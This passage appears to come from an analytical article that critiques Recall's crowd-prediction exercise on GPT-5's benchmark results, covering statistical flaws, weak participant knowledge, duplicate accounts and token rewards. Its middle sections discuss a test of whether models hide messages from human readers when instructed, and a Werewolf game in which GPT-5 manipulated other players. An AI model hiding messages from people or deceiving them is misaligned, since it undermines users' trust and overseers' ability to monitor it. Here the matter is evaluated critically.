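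The win rate seems to be weighted in some way. A plain count of 50 pairings can only give rates in steps of two percentage points, so GPT-5 could have won 24% or 26% of them, but not 24.4%. Recall might also have left out some models or ties.

The margins of error are odd too. Recall reports a 95% confidence interval of 65.5% to 66.1% for GPT-5's win rate. With 400 independent pairings, the margin would be about 4.7 points either way, and with 7.8 million independent predictions it would be about 0.03 points. The reported margin of 0.3 points fits a sample of roughly 90,000, so Recall may have calculated it from the number of users. That would be a mistake, because GPT-5's win rate doesn't become more certain when more people try to guess it.

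The minority's result on deception also depends on the weighting. If Recall calculated the 76.6% and the 24.4% differently, the one-point difference between the minority and the naive rule could be larger, smaller or negative.

Recall announced that it was releasing all the predictions and test results. To test the predictions properly, an analyst would need each user's picks, the time of each pick and GPT-5's result in every pairing. The analyst could then check whether people favoured GPT-5 more strongly in the pairings it won than in those it lost. The snapshot contains only the picks, so it isn't enough for this check.

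### How much participants seem to have known

In the snapshot, participants barely distinguished between strong and weak opponents. Claude Opus 4, one of the best models available at the time, got 25.1% of the picks against GPT-5, while Ministral 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, got 24.1%. On code generation, people gave Google's small Gemma 3n 4B a slightly better chance than Claude Opus 4.

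The snapshot also includes image generation, a ninth skill that is missing from the final results. Llemma, a text-only mathematics model, got 25.7% of the picks against GPT-5 on this skill.

If half of all picks were coin flips and the other half always went to GPT-5, every opponent would get 25% on every skill. The real figures were mostly between 20% and 30%. This doesn't prove that half the participants clicked at random. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, both strong models, had the highest averages, at 31.4% and 29.9%, which suggests some knowledge. But most of the 7.8 million predictions probably contained very little information about the particular skill or opponent.

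Participants favoured GPT-5 to score higher on deception about as strongly as on ethics and harm avoidance, which casts doubt on Recall's suggestion that fear of advanced AI may have led them to expect deception. A frightened crowd seems unlikely to expect the same model to be both unusually deceptive and unusually ethical. A simpler explanation is that people expected the new model to score higher on everything. The snapshot lists the deception test as "Hidden Messages", and a participant who saw only that name might not have realised that a high score was bad.

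### Deceptive or just obedient?

Recall describes the deception test as a measure of whether models "would hide messages from human readers when instructed". It also says that higher scores meant a greater *ability* to deceive, but on its results page it says the test showed how *willing* models were to hide messages.

Suppose three models are told to hide a warning in a poem so that a human reader won't notice it. The first refuses, the second tries but leaves the warning obvious, and the third succeeds. The first two get low scores, although only the first refused to deceive. The third gets a high score for doing what it was told, much as it would on another of Recall's tests, which measured whether models obeyed an instruction not to use em dashes.

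A user who wants to know whether a model will deceive her needs a different test. A model might hide a message in a poem on request but never lie about its own work, or it might refuse to hide the message and still lie about its work. GPT-5 may have scored low because it refused more often than older models, because it was worse at hiding text, or because the graders applied some other rule. Anyone with the individual responses could find out which.

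The Decoder reported on a competition in which AI models played Werewolf, a party game where two players secretly work against four others. GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games, and as a werewolf it kept up a manipulation rate of 93% through the first two days, which no other model managed. The rules of Werewolf require lying, so this doesn't show that GPT-5 deceives its users. But a participant who predicted that GPT-5 would be unusually good at deception would have been right about this game, though wrong about Recall's test.

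### Rewards and duplicate accounts

In its launch statement on Product Hunt, Recall promised rewards for contributing but didn't say how large they would be or whether correct predictions would earn more. The rewards became clearer in October, when Recall (2025) announced an airdrop, a free distribution of cryptocurrency tokens. Those eligible included the top 250,000 users on a leaderboard of points earned by voting in competitions and taking part in other activities. The announcement doesn't mention Predict by name, but CoinMarketCap's *How to Participate in Potential Recall Airdrop* advised people who hoped for tokens to do all the available tasks and check for new ones every week.

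There is good evidence that Recall had many duplicate accounts overall. Recall announced that it had removed "farming rings", groups of accounts that did the same things at the same time or got their money from the same source. Fuul's *How Recall transformed its community from points to long term stakers* says that over 900,000 participants had earned points, that much of the activity was probably automated, and that checks filtered out more than 300,000 duplicate accounts. Fuul sold Recall the software for the airdrop, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem it helped to solve. Some of the 300,000 accounts may also have belonged to real people who didn't verify them.

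Nobody has published a count of duplicate accounts in Predict itself. If duplicates were as common in Predict as among all of Recall's users, about a third of its accounts were fake, but this is a guess. Recall called its 158,175 participants "humans", but the identity checks described in Human Passport's *Recall + Fuul* took place after the predictions had closed, when people claimed their tokens. The number of accounts is also uncertain, because Recall's results page gives both 158,175 and 159,973.

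The comments under the launch statement suggest that some people took part for the rewards. Several consist of little more than "vote done" or "LFG", an expression of enthusiasm common among cryptocurrency traders. These comments are weak evidence, because people also write them just to support a project.

People who claimed tokens in Recall's airdrop could have the full amount if they waited a year, or 10% of it immediately. According to Fuul, 45,442 of the 79,645 claimants took the 10%. This suggests that most of them had little interest in Recall's long-term plans, though they may also have expected the token's price to collapse.

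### No second round so far

There seems to be no independent analysis of the predictions, and Recall doesn't appear to have repeated the exercise with a later model. Its token launched on 15 October 2025, and The Defiant's *Recall Announces Launch of ERC-20 Token on Base October 15* reported that Recall's first markets would be about AI agents that trade cryptocurrency. Recall later ran a contest in which AI models predicted American football results.

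Recall's most interesting idea is untested because there has been no second round. Its co-founder believed that some people have a better sense than others of how models behave, and hoped to identify them. The 45,576 users who bet against the consensus on deception would be an obvious group to follow. Their also beating a naive rule on the next model would suggest that they have skill.

### A more informative version

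Participants should state probabilities instead of only picking a winner. In Recall's game, someone who thought GPT-5 had a 55% chance of winning and someone who was certain of it made the same pick. If everyone thinks GPT-5 has a 60% chance of winning, all of them will pick it, so the share of picks doesn't measure the probability the crowd would give. With stated probabilities, the organiser could calculate a Brier score and check whether people were more confident about the pairings they got right.

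An outside evaluator with no stake in the outcome should write and run the tests. It could publish a few sample prompts beforehand and keep the rest secret until after testing. For deception, it should report separately how often a model deceives when told to and how often it does so unprompted, because these are different risks. Forecasting should close before testing starts, and certainly before the model's release. More than a quarter of the predictions in Recall's total came after the 6 August snapshot, and GPT-5 was released on 7 August, so some participants may have been able to try the model before predicting.

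The organiser should also choose the naive rules in advance, including "always pick the new model" and "the new model will be safer", and ask enough separate questions to show whether the crowd can beat them. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same test, Recall's 400 pairings give only about as much information as 16 independent questions. Asking the crowd to predict each model's actual score would be more useful than comparing the new model with more opponents, and repeating the exercise for several new models would help most.

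Finally, the organiser should verify participants before they forecast and pay them for accuracy instead of activity. This would make the crowd much smaller, but a random sample of 500 verified people would still estimate the share who favour GPT-5 to within about four percentage points, and they would be few enough for the organiser to ask why.
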